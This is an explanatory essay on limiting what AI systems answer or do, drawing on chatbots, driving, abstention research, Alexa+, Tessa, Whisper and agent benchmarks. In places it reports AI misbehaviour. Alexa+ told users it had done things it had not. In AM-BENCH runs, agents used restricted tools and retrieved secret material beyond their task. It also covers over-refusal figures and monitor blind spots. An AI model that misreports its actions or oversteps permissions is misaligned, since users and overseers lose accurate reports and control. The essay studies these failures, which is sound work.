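An older kind of chatbot works by intent classification, matching each message to one of a fixed list of actions, such as transferring money or reading out a balance. Its users don't know the list, so they ask for things it can't do. A classifier that must choose from the list then matches the request to an action the user didn't ask for.

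*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of this problem, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents and another 1,200 that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The researchers, who worked at the chatbot company Clinc, gathered both sets from the same kind of paid online workers, so that a gate could not recognise the outside queries by their style.

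The researchers tested three ways to detect out-of-scope queries. The first treated "out of scope" as a 151st intent, with its own training examples. The second rejected a query when the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. The third used a separate model to decide whether a query was in scope before the classifier saw it. BERT, then a leading language model, identified the right intent for about 96 percent of in-scope queries. With the extra intent, it detected only 40 percent of out-of-scope queries when trained on 100 out-of-scope examples, and 59 percent when trained on 250. With a confidence threshold, it detected 52 percent. The best result was 66 percent, from the chatbot platform Rasa, which was less accurate than BERT on in-scope queries.

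In the invented service above, a gate had to catch at least 60 percent of outside cases to keep the narrow system ahead of the general model. Chatbots need a better gate because none of the 150 actions fits an outside query, so every outside query that gets through produces a wrong response. If the narrow system were likewise wrong on every outside case it answered, its gate would have to catch about 85 percent of them, far more than any system in the 2019 test caught.

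Training examples help, but good examples of outside queries are hard to collect because such queries are defined only by not matching any listed intent. When Larson and colleagues asked workers for outside queries, only about 69 percent of the results fell outside the 150 intents, and the people checking them needed to know the whole list. A company can now build a chatbot on a general model with no list of intents, but researchers still test new detectors on Larson and colleagues' dataset. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) is one example.

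### Where a driverless car may drive

Engineers call the scope of a driverless car its operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as the conditions under which a system is intended to operate safely, including the weather, the area and the time of day. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites a 2020 British Standards Institution specification that provides a vocabulary for describing these domains.

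Some of these conditions are easy to check while the car is moving. Software can compare the car's position with a map, or stop the service in heavy rain. It is much harder to check whether a street scene resembles the scenes the model learned from. Even on a sunny afternoon inside the permitted area, the car can encounter something absent from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* points out that the permitted conditions and the training data don't always cover the same situations, and that engineers mostly use machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain.

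Older driving systems used separate components to perceive the road, plan a path and control the car, with many hand-written rules. Manufacturers are now moving to end-to-end models, which learn to map readings from cameras and other sensors directly to driving actions. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a growing class of products in which such a model does most of the driving and a person supervises. Manufacturers can keep separate checks on location and weather, but the driver has to notice when the model cannot handle the situation ahead.

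*Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes that arrangement in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The model uses seven camera views and laser measurements to plan a six-second path, and replans ten times a second. Drivers or safety testers must take over when necessary. Navigation accounted for 35.8 percent of the problems in the takeover records and lane changes for 33.5 percent. These are everyday parts of city driving, so limits on place or weather would not have prevented most of the takeovers. The drivers were correcting mistakes inside the domain as well as taking over at its limits. Their corrections became training data for the model.

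Engineers are also developing automatic monitors. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes one that checks whether a model's description of its next manoeuvre in words matches its planned path. It would catch a car that announces a left turn but plans a right one, but would miss a mistake that appears in both the description and the plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) expects practical systems to need software that constrains or monitors the learned planner. Such software would limit the car's actions more than its inputs. The same survey finds that most published work on these models offers better test results but few formal guarantees of safety.

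### Whether general models decline

A user can ask a general model about anything, so the model itself often has to screen out questions it shouldn't answer directly. Researchers use the term "abstention" for when a model withholds a direct answer, whether by admitting that it doesn't know, asking for a missing detail or pointing out a false assumption. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and who asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight, which is needed to work out the dose.

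Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer. Some concern things nobody knows, some rest on false premises and some leave out essential facts. The researchers made some of these by stripping mathematics and science problems down to the final question. They tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Another model judged the responses, and its judgments matched those of human annotators 88 percent of the time.

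Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical ones. Size made almost no difference among Meta's Llama models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Two of them abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics. They often expressed doubt in their written working, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

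These models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. Deleting part of a textbook problem is also an artificial way to make a question unanswerable. *EARS* (2026), a paper on abstention in systems of several models, warns that such altered questions may not reflect what users ask. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding about training is likely to hold for longer, because the cause is how developers reward models.

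If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing is never worse than declining to answer. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward so that a fallback such as "I don't know" earns $c$, while a correct answer still earns 1 and an error 0. A model should then answer only when its chance of being correct is above $c$, which is the old cost rule in another form.

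The reward did not work well with standard training. In a maze experiment, a model that could either find the exit or retreat to a safe square learned within a few steps to retreat every time. By then it hardly ever tried the maze, so training had almost no successes to reinforce. Arora and colleagues instead maximised

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c \log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of error. As success becomes very rare, the first term falls steeply, and this keeps pushing the model to try.

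They used this objective to train small language models on mathematics, with an instruction in each prompt setting the degree of caution. On problems from AIME, an American school competition, the most cautious instruction reduced the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Since the original model solved at most 20.9 percent of the problems, the cautious one answered at most about 27 percent, and at least a third of those answers were wrong. It had mostly learned to act as a gate, withholding its bad guesses.

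Models can also decline too much. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. But declining can also prevent false answers. Two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8 percent of the subjects correctly. Llama declined far more often and gave false descriptions of 30.0 percent of the subjects, compared with 58.7 percent for Gemma. Llama therefore had 69 percent coverage and was wrong in 44 percent of its answers, while Gemma had 97 percent coverage and was wrong in 60 percent.

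Which of these a user should prefer depends on how much harm an error does. Some benchmarks use a fixed formula to weigh errors against refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts a refusal as zero, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. That threshold would be far too low for many medical decisions. By this measure, the perfect gate in the worked example would lower the narrow system's score from 77.6 to 73.6, because the system answers about 60 percent of the outside cases correctly.

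Even a well-chosen confidence threshold misses some questions that a model should decline. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested small models on questions they answered correctly, questions they got wrong and questions with no answer. Confidence was higher for correct answers, but it barely separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions. Recognising unanswerable questions required a different signal. A company that uses a general model may therefore need a separate check on whether the model should be given a question, similar to what Larson and colleagues tried with their chatbots. Kirichenko and colleagues partly achieved this by using a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, to list the situations in which it should abstain. This raised recall without a significant increase in needless refusals.

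### People whom the gates turned away

Gates can make a service look better by removing the people it serves worst. Chen and Chen (2026) make this argument about eye screening in *From validation to public health impact*. Cataracts, small pupils and poor imaging conditions produce ungradable photographs, and they may be more common among people who already have trouble getting care. If researchers leave those photographs out of accuracy calculations, the programme looks safer and more effective than it is. Chen and Chen want programmes to publish rejection rates by clinic, camera, age and, where appropriate, ethnicity.

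Such figures can differ between groups of patients. *Retinograd-AI* (2025) describes an automatic quality check for images of inherited eye disease and reports that the check passed 80.2 percent of images from White patients and 67.7 percent from Asian patients. It passed only 39 percent of images from patients under 15. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in image quality, but patients whose images fail the check still don't get a result.

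Referral doesn't always make up for this. In a Rwandan screening programme, only 53.4 percent of people referred for diabetic retinopathy attended, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026). If the 200 people in the worked example attended at the same rate, 93 of them would never get an answer. The gated service would still make fewer errors than the general model, but many patients might have been better off with an answer from the general model, which was 93 percent accurate.

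This is a good argument for general models when a case is out of scope only because the narrow system never learned about it. Nebot and Berrio Perez report early evidence that end-to-end driving models handle rare road situations that are hard to list in advance for a rule-based system. Some of that evidence comes from cars with a person ready to take over, so it is weaker evidence of how the models would perform alone.

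The argument is much weaker when the input lacks the necessary information, because a more capable model can't recover it. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that human graders in India found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts. The software flagged only four eyes as ungradable and graded the rest, so a person with a cataract could have received a retinopathy result from a picture that barely showed the retina.

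Staff can sometimes get a better photograph by dilating the patient's pupils. In an American study that Tran and colleagues reviewed, 90 percent of patients at primary care clinics had usable images at the first attempt, although most camera operators had no previous experience. The figure rose to 97 percent when staff dilated the pupils of those who needed it.

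## Restricting what the system can answer or do

Retina-grading software may assign a grade to a photograph of a thumb, but it can't return a prescription because it can only output grades from a short list.

A chatbot that sorts messages into 50 intents has the same protection. It can pick the wrong intent, but it can't invent a fifty-first. If $Y$ is the set of 50 and $f(x)$ is the chatbot's choice for message $x$, then for every message, however strange,

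$$f(x) \in Y$$

A fixed list of actions limits the system in every case, because engineers build the limit into the software and it doesn't depend on what the model learned. An error rate measured on test cases, by contrast, applies only to similar cases. A fixed list also lets people review the system before launch. A bank's staff can read through 50 actions and ask how much harm each would do at the wrong moment. If they take "close account" off the list, no misunderstood message can close an account. Nobody can review free text this way, because a model that writes 20 words, choosing each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about $10^{94}$ possible answers.

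### Answers, formats and actions

People often treat three different limits as one.

| Limit | Example | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of answers | The reply must be "approve", "decline" or "refer" | An answer nobody planned for | The wrong choice among the three |
| Fixed format | The reply must contain a drug name and a dose in milligrams | A missing dose, or a paragraph where a program expects a number | 50 mg when the right dose is 5 mg |
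| Fixed list of permitted actions | An assistant may read a calendar and add events | Deleting an event or sending an email | An event on the wrong day, or a false report of having added one |

Narrow pipelines often had all three, so their builders had little reason to tell them apart. With a general model, a company can keep one and drop the others. Amazon did this with its voice assistant, Alexa, keeping a list of commands for controlling devices and letting language models handle the conversation.

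### Alexa's move from templates to language models

Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* describes the older design for outside developers, whose add-ons Amazon calls skills. The developer lists up to 250 intents for a skill and writes sample phrases for each, with blanks, called slots, for the details. When a user asks a travel skill to "plan a trip from Seattle to Portland on Friday", Alexa matches the words to an intent named PlanMyTrip and puts the two cities and the date into its slots. The developer's code receives the intent and slot values and acts on them. Developers can also set rules for valid slot values, write the questions Alexa asks when a value is missing, and require the user to confirm the request before the skill acts on it.

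Amazon's own Alexa features relied on small machine-learning models and thousands of hand-written rules, according to *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024). This made the commands predictable but hard to use. Werner Vogels of Amazon recalls in *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025) that developers had to anticipate exact phrases and users had to remember them.

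Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, uses language models to turn requests into actions. Amazon engineers explained the steps in a conference talk, which Kazuya published as a transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*. In their example, a dog owner wants an alert whenever nobody has fed the dog by noon. A language model first chooses an "expert", a group of tools for one kind of task, such as reminders or calendars. Next it chooses one of that expert's APIs, the commands through which one program operates another. It then works out which details the command needs, such as the time, the condition and the wording of the alert, and fills them in. Finally, the system runs the command.

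People still write the commands, so part of the old output set survives. The model now does the work of getting from a person's words to a command, which developers used to specify phrase by phrase. Luu Tran, one of the engineers, points out that errors compound along the way. If each of the four choices were right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right only 92 percent of the time:

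$$0.98^4 \approx 0.92$$

To get the chain right 99 percent of the time, each choice would have to be right about 99.75 percent of the time.

The list of commands doesn't prevent mistakes in the details. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team, described a language model responding to "it looks dark in here" with a permitted action, turning on a light, but specifying a light that the home didn't have. Telling the model which lights the household owned helped with lighting requests but made it worse at playing music, where the information was irrelevant. Former employees told Goldman about a similar conflict during training, when tuning the model for music could make it worse at controlling the home. An Amazon spokesperson called the former employees' details "dated".

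### What reviewers found

Kevin Roose's New York Times review, *Alexa got an AI brain transplant* (2025), describes an early version of the new Alexa that ignored a request to cancel an alarm, though the old Alexa had handled the same request hundreds of times. When Roose asked it to find the box grater that the review site Wirecutter recommended and add it to a shopping cart, it named the wrong grater and attributed the choice to Wirecutter. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, told Roose that language models had made the assistant more creative but less reliable, and that Amazon had combined more than 70 models to deal with this.

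The technology reviewer David Pogue tested a later version of Alexa on 135 tasks for *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* (2026), and it got about half right. When Pogue reported a plumbing emergency, the screen offered four answers for when he needed help. He chose "ASAP" aloud, and the assistant replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." A program that accepted only those four answers could have misheard "ASAP", but it couldn't have made that reply.

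The test doesn't give a general success rate for Alexa+. Pogue used a single Echo Show (a speaker with a screen) lent by Amazon for the review, and took many of the tasks from Amazon's own list of suggestions. He did not try the same tasks on the old Alexa, which could not have done some of them. One faulty link to a Spotify account caused several of the music failures. Amazon replied that most customers were having a better experience and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs, but it gave no success rate.

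More than one review describes Alexa+ saying it had done something it hadn't. It told Pogue it had created a playlist of Broadway opening numbers, but the feature didn't work with Spotify and the music that played included a finale. *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* (Del Rey, 2025) describes the assistant saying that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. Restricting an assistant to a list of permitted actions doesn't prevent it from making such false claims.

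The new design also has advantages. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* describes several months of use in one reviewer's home. The reviewer could ask for "the light over the sink" without knowing its exact name, and Alexa+ turned on the fan in response to a remark that the bathroom was damp. It also carried out several commands given in one sentence and understood a five-year-old whose pauses and repeated words the old version couldn't handle. The old Alexa had become so unreliable that the reviewer had started moving the household's devices to other systems. Even in Pogue's test, calendar requests worked flawlessly with the new version.

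By July 2026 Alexa+ was available to everyone in the United States and Canada, with early access in eight other countries, according to Amazon's overview of the service. ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) reported that early access opened in Japan on October 29. Rao's *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features* (2026) describes further upgrades for televisions, including better reasoning, due from November 2026 into 2027. Amazon (2026) states that hundreds of millions of customers use the new Alexa and talk to it two to three times more than before. The increase suggests people find it useful, but it doesn't measure success, because repeated attempts at the same request also count as use. Pogue, for example, had to repeat the word "Grubhub" several times to order dinner.

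### Tessa and the end of the script

Clinical researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders in women at risk. It led users through eight conversations on subjects such as exercise and images in the media, and gave replies the researchers had written in advance. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk. Concerns about weight and body shape fell more among women who used Tessa than among women on a waiting list.

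The scripted replies sometimes praised users who showed signs of disordered eating. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one said it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence. When asked for a small healthy eating goal, another user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa praised the user's hard work.

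Each of these replies looks harmless on its own. The harm came from the combination of comment and reply, so reading every reply before launch would not have been enough to find it. The team found it by reading transcripts, which took no more than 60 hours over six months, plus meetings. They replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and chose between replies using software that classed comments as positive, negative or unsure. In the last 26,305 lines of user comments, the only errors they found were several minor ones. But the new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question and didn't mention the danger of not eating. Tessa also couldn't explain its own phrase "no fat talk" when a user asked what it meant.

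A chatbot that writes its own replies could have answered that question. Cass, the company that operated Tessa, gave it this ability in 2022, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The following spring, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled for years with an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with these disorders. Tessa went on to recommend losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than the body uses. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, 2023, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

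Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the new feature. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told the association about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. In either case, the trial had tested a chatbot with fixed replies, so its results could no longer be relied on for the version people were using.

NEDA had already received a complaint in October 2022, when Tessa advised someone to choose healthy snacks over chips. Rauws said this advice came from a script, though Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it. The wording disappeared soon after the complaint. Deleting a scripted sentence ensures that no later user receives it, whereas a system that generates its answers may give similar advice again after one answer is corrected. Rauws said Cass had also dealt with an unsuitable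 generated answer in early 2023, before Maxwell's conversation.

Generated replies can also help people. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot designed for treatment, with 210 adults, including some at high risk of eating disorders. Symptoms fell more among users than among people on a waiting list (*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, Psychiatric News, 2025). Neither trial compared scripted with generated replies, so they don't show which works better. Some services still use scripts. Users of one scripted chatbot, JEM, reported high satisfaction (*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*).

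### Sentences that nobody said

Speech transcription has a large set of possible outputs, because people can say words in almost any order. Older systems constrained the output by matching short stretches of audio to speech sounds, and those sounds to words in a pronunciation dictionary. A separate model of word order helped choose between candidates such as "two" and "too". Each word had to match some part of the recording, so a typical error was a wrong word in roughly the right place.

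Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, generates a transcript one piece at a time. If $x$ is the recording and $w_i$ is the next piece of text, the model estimates

$$P(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Whisper's predictions depend on the earlier words as well as the sound. This helps it handle accents and background noise, since context can fill in what the recording didn't capture clearly. But relying on context can also lead Whisper to insert words during a pause, when nobody spoke.

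*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested the speech-to-text system Whisper on recordings of people with aphasia, a disorder that makes it harder to produce or understand language, and of a comparison group. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. In one recording, someone described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript included a false statement that he killed a number of people. The researchers judged 38 percent of the invented passages to be harmful, for example because they described violence or made false associations. Invented passages appeared in 1.7 percent of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2 percent from the comparison group. They were more common in recordings with longer stretches without speech.

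Many developers now run a speech detector that removes silent stretches before the model receives the audio. This input gate helps with pauses, but the model can still invent words while someone is talking. OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe models, released in March 2025, had lower word error rates than Whisper in the company's tests. That measure counts wrong, missing and added words together, so it doesn't separately measure how many invented sentences remain. Users who keep the recording can check a suspicious sentence against it.

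### Putting limits back around a general model

Developers can restore a fixed format with structured output. They write a schema, a machine-readable description of the form an answer must take. As the model writes, software works out the set $A$ of next pieces that could still lead to a valid answer and rules out all others. If the model gives piece $t$ the probability $p(t)$, the new probability is

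$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in A$$

and zero for every other piece. As long as the model finishes its answer, the result will fit the schema. A schema can also list the allowed values for a field, which restores a fixed list of answers. A company could give a general model the 50 intents this way and never receive a fifty-first.

An answer in a valid format can still be wrong, and forcing a choice can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model classifying a loan application gives "unclear" a probability of 0.90, "approve" 0.06 and "decline" 0.04. If the schema allows only the last two, their probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40. The lender's program then receives "approve", with no sign that "unclear" was by far the most probable answer. Adding "refer to a loan officer" to the allowed answers would let the output reflect that uncertainty, but someone has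 to think of including it.

A tool schema applies the same idea to actions. It names a command and describes the details the command needs. The harness, the software that supplies a general model's context and runs its tools, can reject any proposed command that doesn't fit the schema. If the harness takes its list of lights from the devices in the home, the model can't switch on a light that doesn't exist, but it can still choose the wrong one, such as the bedroom light when someone in the kitchen wants the kitchen light on.

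The schema for a music command doesn't restrict what the assistant tells the user afterwards. Developers can prevent some false reports by having ordinary code write the confirmation from the music service's response, so that "Now playing" appears only if the service has reported that the song is playing. This makes a small part of the conversation scripted again, at the point where users most need it to be accurate.

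Permission lists set out which commands, accounts and sums of money a model may use. The harness can enforce them whatever the model writes, so they give much firmer protection than an instruction in a prompt. Permission to add events to one calendar is narrow, but permission to use a browser while logged in to a customer's account can cover almost anything the customer could do there. Amazon has designed Alexa+ to navigate websites, and its overview gives the example of arranging an oven repair without supervision. A permission list also cannot determine whether the user wants a permitted action now, which may depend on constraints the user never stated.

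Confirmation steps leave that decision to the user. Pogue had to confirm an Uber ride before Alexa+ ordered it, much as the old design let developers require approval for a whole request. This works well when the user can recognise a mistake. The Consumer Reports reviewer noticed that Alexa+ had got both addresses wrong for an Uber ride. Roose caught the wrong grater before buying it, but a shopper who relies on the assistant to find Wirecutter's choice may have no reason to doubt the answer.

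Asking for confirmation every time would also spoil much of what people like about Alexa+. Someone who asks it to turn on the lights, set the thermostat and open the blinds doesn't want to answer three questions. Amazon's engineers already separate actions that are safe to get wrong from those that aren't. To save time, a fast model can start work on a request before a slower, more accurate model has finished, but Luu Tran says the commands it runs early must be harmless or reversible. Alexa+ could use the same distinction to decide when to ask the user, so that it turns on lights immediately but asks before buying anything.

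## What goes wrong when a request leaves out part of the problem

Engineers work out what a lender wants before a credit-scoring model is used. A general model gets its task from the user's request, and people leave things out. A request is underspecified when a needed goal, piece of context or constraint is missing or ambiguous.

Suppose someone meeting friends on Friday asks an assistant for help. "Sort out dinner for Friday" leaves the goal unclear, since the assistant could book a table, order groceries or suggest a recipe. "Book a table at our usual place" has a clear goal but lacks context if the assistant doesn't know which restaurant that is. "Book a table for six at Luigi's at eight" supplies both but leaves out a constraint if the deposit must not go on the joint credit card. The assistant could still make that booking, and nobody would notice a problem until the card statement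 arrived.

Researchers study underspecification by taking a task that a system can already do and removing part of its formulation. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, write the effect as a difference between two scores. If $q$ is the complete request, $q_r$ is the same request with something removed, $a(\cdot)$ is the system's answer and $S$ is the score, then

$$\Delta_r = E\,[\,S(a(q_r);\, q) - S(a(q);\, q)\,]$$

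The researchers mark both answers against the complete request, so a system that responds sensibly to a vague request still loses marks if the user wanted something else. This marking is a fair measure of what the user loses, but it is harsh on the system's judgement.

### Removing the goal, the context or the rules

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. They adapted 48 office and computing tasks, such as writing a sales report, scheduling a customer meeting and setting permissions on a shared folder. For each task, they wrote a full version and six reduced versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing.

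One full request asked the agent to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asked for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with no goal gave only the file's location. For the sales report, the full request told the agent which source was authoritative and how to submit the result. The version with ambiguous context mentioned "available task sources", and the version with missing context left out the guidance on sources and submission.

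The researchers ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two versions of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses. Each combination had three attempts at every version of every task, with a limit of five minutes per attempt:

$$48 \times 7 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = 20{,}160 \text{ runs}$$

A run had to be both complete and compliant to succeed. It was complete if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. It was compliant if the agent kept to the constraints in the full version, including any that its own request left out.

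| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
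| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, and unclear context cut it by 51.3. Unclear context also increased token use the most. Agents used 66,600 more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run than with full instructions, possibly because they had to find and compare several sources. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0.

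A user will notice if a report never arrives, and may notice if it adds up the wrong sales. A broken constraint is harder to spot because the work looks finished. When requests left out the constraints, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule that the full instructions included.

In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on website access logs 12 times, six times with full instructions and six with ambiguous constraints. The 12 reports were identical, byte for byte, but the agent had broken the rules in five of the runs. In at least one of those five, it had retrieved secret material that the report didn't need. A reviewer could have detected the violations only by checking the record of the agent's actions.

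### Can an agent break a rule that nobody gave it?

It seems unfair to say that an agent broke a rule it was never told, and this objection is largely right for the versions with missing constraints. The researchers had planted restricted tools in the tasks to see whether agents would use them. In the full version of the meeting task, one such tool was described as exporting privileged material that exposed credentials and wasn't needed. In the version without constraints, the same tool was described as "Get the complete validation packet for this task", and the request invited the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful. A new employee given those instructions would have done nothing wrong by opening the packet.

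The success rate of zero is therefore mostly due to the design. It doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, or how often they come across restricted material in ordinary work.

The results for ambiguous constraints are harder to dismiss. In that version of the meeting task, the request still told the agent not to retrieve clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions made the restricted files sound like part of the job. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents complied in fewer than half of the runs and asked the user for information or permission in only 5.8 percent. When full instructions stated the restrictions plainly, agents complied almost every time.

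What happened matters more to the user than whether the agent is to blame. If only a manager knows a company's rule about customer records, an agent has no way to follow it. A permission list could have blocked the restricted tools whatever the request said, but someone would still have had to think of the rule and add it to the list.

### Asking the user

An agent can make up for an incomplete request by asking about it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents asked for information in 31.8 percent of runs with a missing goal, 15.6 percent with missing context and 4.9 percent with missing constraints. This makes sense, because an agent that knows the goal can see a clear way to finish even when a constraint is missing, but without a goal it doesn't know what to do next.

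Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. Let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked a question in a run and 0 otherwise, let $J$ be 1 if the run succeeded, and let $F$ be the success rate of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. The estimated result is

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

Each run in which the agent asks a question gets the score the system would have had with full instructions. Estimated success rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when goals were missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when constraints were missing. These estimates are too high, because they assume the agent gets a complete answer and don't count any rule it broke before asking.

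How often an agent asked depended heavily on the harness. Across the six reduced versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 percent of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0 percent in OpenClaw. Success with full instructions also did not reliably predict success without them. The two GPT-5.6 models ranked first and second on the full tasks but fourth and fifth on the reduced ones, so a company that tested models only on well-written tasks could easily have picked the wrong one for its staff.

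In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed parts of tasks and gave agents a simulated user they could question. This user was a language model that had seen the original task and answered only questions about the removed parts. The 285 reduced tasks came from three existing benchmarks of office work, software repair and tool use. For tool use, the researchers kept only tasks that three reference models had each solved at least once in three attempts. The table gives the share of tool-use tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

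| Model | Complete task | Reduced task | Reduced task, able to ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking recovered between 43 and 67 percent of what each model had lost. The way the researchers selected the tasks explains the perfect scores in the first column. It also affected the size of the drop, because half of the reduced tasks were ones that agents had failed in every earlier trial without the missing information. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how much a good answer helps than to how much vague requests hurt in everyday use. The models are also about a year old.

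The value of asking clarifying questions varied by type of work. On software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of runs, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent and did not improve, though it started higher, at 79 percent. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Another model, used as a judge, found unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any.

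People who delegate a long task usually want to avoid interruptions, so an agent has to weigh the value of an answer against the interruption. Pu and colleagues changed this balance by adding a description of the user to the system prompt. When theitem described the user as waiting to answer questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When it described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, the model asked 124. Its average progress on the tasks improved by 25.6 points with the available user and 16.7 points with the executive. A company's system prompt can therefore determine whether an agent discovers a gap in the user's request, even if the user never sees that prompt.

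A vague detail can be worse than a missing one. When the researchers replaced a detail with words such as "the file" or "an appropriate color", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the detail sometimes made it easier for the agents to notice that something was missing. The agents tested by Huang and colleagues likewise asked about missing goals more than twice as often as about ambiguous ones, though they still succeeded less often when the goal was missing.

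### Questions that users can answer

A question doesn't help an agent if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem in software development. They rewrote issues, which are written bug reports or requests for changes, to leave out information such as the error message or the steps that trigger the bug. A separate model then asked questions before a coding agent started work, and a simulated user answered them from the original issue.

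The coding agent fixed 41.6 percent of 250 issues when it had the full text and 22.4 percent when parts were missing. The agent fixed 35.6 percent when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per issue. The researchers also trained a much smaller model to ask about information that mattered and that a user was likely to have. With this model, the agent fixed 36.8 percent after an average of 3.0 questions, recovering three-quarters of the loss.

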